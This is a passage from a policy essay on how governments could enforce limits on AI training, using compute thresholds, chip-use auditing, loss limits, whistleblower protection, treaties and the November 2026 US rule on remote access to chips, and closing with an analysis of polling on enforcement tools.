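The electricity figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. The cost figures use the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The B300 is much faster than the chip in the calculation, so the true costs would be lower.

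Forty megawatts would supply more than 30,000 American homes. A site that uses that much power is hard to hide, though from outside it looks like any other large data centre. By contrast, 290 chips fit in one room, and thousands of companies and universities could afford to rent them. A data centre with 29,000 chips could host a hundred runs of 10²⁴ operations at once, each for a different customer.

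A low threshold therefore requires broader monitoring. At a threshold of 10²⁶, officials could watch a modest number of very large sites and companies. At 10²⁴, they would have to know what ordinary cloud customers were doing with their computers, including many customers with no interest in frontier AI. Support for a "pause" might change if voters knew that the government would monitor their employer's computing.

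Small developers can't get around a high threshold just by training for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 290 chips would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

### Checking what companies do with their chips

Even when officials know where the chips are, they still have to find out what they are used for, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to verify a slowdown from companies' own records. Each company would log the chip-hours for each computing job, along with details such as the chip type, user and model. It would classify each job as research into more capable AI or as something else, such as serving customers, and publish the totals. In their example, this research takes 66% of a company's computing without a slowdown and 20% with one.

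A company that wanted to keep racing could misreport its work, and Dean and Larsen argue that basic logging wouldn't be robust enough to prevent this. With stricter auditing, they think the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company with a million chips could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Auditing of that quality suits a slowdown better than a ban, because it could confirm that a company had cut research from 66% of its computing to 20% but could miss a forbidden training run.

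AI companies have started to publish some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees AI agents. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents. This could give a future regulator a tested method, but it isn't yet enforcement, because the company can ask the evaluators to leave.

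Inspectors might also measure the models themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A model that gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next has a loss of −ln *p* on that token, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

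A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because a company can't avoid it by training a better model with less compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless published the company's loss figures and wants to work on shared measures. An outsider can't check such figures by counting chips, so a regulator would need access to unreleased models.

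Records and tests also miss anything a company hides from inspectors, so enforcement would depend partly on employees. An engineer who knows about a secret project may be more useful to a regulator than electricity records. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would protect AI workers who report safety risks or legal violations to the government, and override non-disclosure agreements that stop them from speaking out.

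### Penalties and other countries

American companies have offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of American courts, so the government can punish them if it catches them breaking a limit. How severe the punishment is probably matters less than how likely they are to be caught. The 20-year prison terms that Sanders and Casar propose would worry an engineer at a frontier lab with inspectors in the building much more than someone training a model in secret.

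Foreign developers are harder to punish, though the United States and its allies can refuse to sell them chips. The alternative is a treaty. In 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation described one possible design to survey respondents, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons (*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Member countries would set rules for large-scale AI, such as requiring that human operators can always shut it down. They would disclose their large projects to an international agency, let it inspect them, and press non-members to do the same.

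The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that come from a few facilities, and inspectors can count them. A finished model is a file, so a thief can copy it without the owner losing anything. A treaty would have to stop developers from training a dangerous model, because inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

The United States and China have agreed on nothing close to this, and none of the reported terms limits training or lets inspectors into a data centre. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a summit with no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI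 (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global AI regulation at the November meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi's statement weakens the argument that a treaty is impossible because China would never discuss one. But calling for coordination is easy for Xi, and it doesn't show that China would accept inspections.

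### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has begun using several of these tools against Chinese AI companies. It had already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that they also needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But Chinese developers could still rent computing power from data centres owned by others in countries such as Malaysia. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

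Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China may buy with a licence, scores roughly

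2,000 × 8 = 16,000,

so the threshold is about 750 of these chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 39 days, and one of 10²⁵ in a little over a year. The rule is therefore aimed at large training projects, but it is strict enough to affect companies well below the frontier.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting its chips between linked buildings. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. They must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

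*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes further controls on chip exports to five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there don't need licences if they file monthly reports. The Commerce Department could impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. In effect, the department is asking other governments to help enforce an American rule without a treaty.

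The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The same chips can train a chatbot or recommend videos, so somebody has to check that an exempt data centre is running what its operator says it is.

Early signs suggest that the rule could slow Chinese developers. The AI company Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the gap could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release a new flagship model by the end of 2026 but may have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts are weak evidence because they come from anonymous sources within weeks of the rule taking effect. If they are right, chip controls can delay development but not stop it, which would make them more useful during a short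 American pause than under a permanent ban.

An earlier case is less encouraging. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The case was still under criminal investigation in November 2026. A two-year investigation may lead to punishment for an illegal 100-day training run, but it would end too late to stop the run.

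Diplomacy can also slow enforcement. When Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the delay might have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. A president who wanted good relations with Beijing might be just as slow to act on evidence that a Chinese company had broken a limit on AI training.

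The chip rule is only a partial test of how a pause would work, because its purpose is to keep the United States ahead. American companies have much more reason to support restrictions on their Chinese rivals than they would have to help the government find and stop their own training runs.

### Cheaper training and copied models

The best technical argument against enforcement by counting chips is that developers need fewer of them each year. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Some of those agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips big enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov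 pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of them.

A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss many important models. Detecting smaller runs is less of a problem, since even a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2,900 chips and about four megawatts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. An agency with enough staff could examine that many.

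The bigger problem is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds a year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 29,000 chips in 2026 would take about 3,200 in 2028 and fewer than 300 by early 2031. An agency could enforce a two-year pause by watching only large sites, but to enforce a permanent ban on the same abilities, it would eventually have to watch sites as small as a single room. Polls rarely distinguish between enforcing a pause and enforcing a ban, although a ban would be much harder to enforce. A restriction that also slowed research into training methods would give the agency more time.

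A capable model might also stay under a threshold because training a model to reason can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* still calls thresholds "one of the best options available" for picking out models that deserve further scrutiny.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, in which they train a model on a stronger model's answers. This has helped Chinese companies compete at much lower cost. But one of The Business Times' sources said that Z.AI's flagship model was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. And if a pause stopped American companies from releasing stronger models, imitators would have nothing new to copy from them.

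Chinese companies can respond to chip controls by using chips more efficiently or making their own. In late November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that it performed like models with two to three trillion. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States and its allies could use their control of advanced chips to support a restriction for years. That advantage will shrink as Chinese chips improve, and refusing to sell gives China more reason to improve them.

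Frontier companies such as OpenAI are easy to find, so enforcing a limit against them looks feasible for now, if Congress gives an agency inspectors and the power to enter their buildings. Permanently enforcing a limit with a low threshold against every developer in the world would require cooperation from China and more monitoring than any government has tried.

### What pollsters have asked about enforcement

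Pollsters have asked about several tools that enforcement would need, but usually for another purpose. The AI Policy Institute's June survey has the most such questions.

| Proposal | All, for | All, against | Democrats, for | Republicans, for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI developers protect their systems from foreign theft | 70% | 14% | 65% | 71% |
| Protect AI whistleblowers | 69% | 14% | 68% | 70% |
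| Formal safety review before release, like that for new drugs | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Limit sharing of AI hardware and software with adversaries | 64% | 16% | 61% | 72% |
| Develop shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% | 55% | 49% |

The option described only a "formal review process" before a model's wide release and didn't specify what would happen to a model that failed, though the comparison with new drugs suggests a regulator that can refuse approval, as the Food and Drug Administration can. Review before release also comes too late to enforce a pause, because by then the model exists and the company may be using it internally.

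Of the enforcement tools, whistleblower protection probably has the most secure support. The poll question described the actual bill, named a Republican and a Democratic sponsor, and included the objection that employees might leak company secrets. Naming both sponsors may have raised support, but Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically.

Among Republicans, 72% supported denying technology to adversaries, while 49% supported shared international standards. The gap among Democrats was only six points. A Republican lawmaker who wanted to restrict AI might therefore find voters more receptive to chip controls than to a treaty. However, the question about adversaries presented the policy as a way to protect national security. Someone who supports it because they want America to win the AI race could easily oppose slowing down American companies.

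The only question here that described international inspections is older, from February 2024. The Program for Public Consultation briefed 3,610 registered voters from an opt-in panel on the treaty modelled on nuclear inspections, and 77% wanted the United States to work towards it, including 84% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans. The briefing said some experts feared AI could become uncontrollable and others thought this fear unrealistic. Majorities in both parties found the argument against the treaty convincing, but more people found the argument for it convincing.

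Respondents thus supported inspections after reading a case against them, which is better evidence of support than answers to a question asked without opposing arguments. But they were judging an attempt to negotiate a treaty, so their answers don't show whether they would support one that China had refused to sign. The proposal also didn't specify how members would put pressure on other countries, which might mean anything from a diplomatic protest to a trade war. And it combined inspections with shutdown and security rules that hardly anyone would oppose, so a voter could support the package mainly to ensure that people could always turn the AI off.

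Support for the shared standards in the institute's 2026 survey was 22 points lower, even though these involved no inspections. The institute had warned respondents that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies and that China might carry on without restrictions. The surveys also differed in their samples, briefings and dates, so the warning can't explain the whole difference, but a real treaty debate would have to deal with the problem it raised.

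The June survey included no question about prison terms for developers, monitoring how companies and cloud customers use their computers, or pausing AI if China refused to, and none of the other polls discussed so far included a direct one. The closest questions to pausing without China were the May 2026 Fox News question about coordinating with other countries and the Napolitan question about strict rules and China's lead, but neither described a pause.

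Pollsters could fill these gaps with a few follow-up questions. They could ask people who want an off switch whether a federal official should be able to cut the power to a private data centre, and whether that official should need a court order first. They could ask supporters of a pause whether it should continue if China kept training larger models, and whether cloud companies should report what their customers do.
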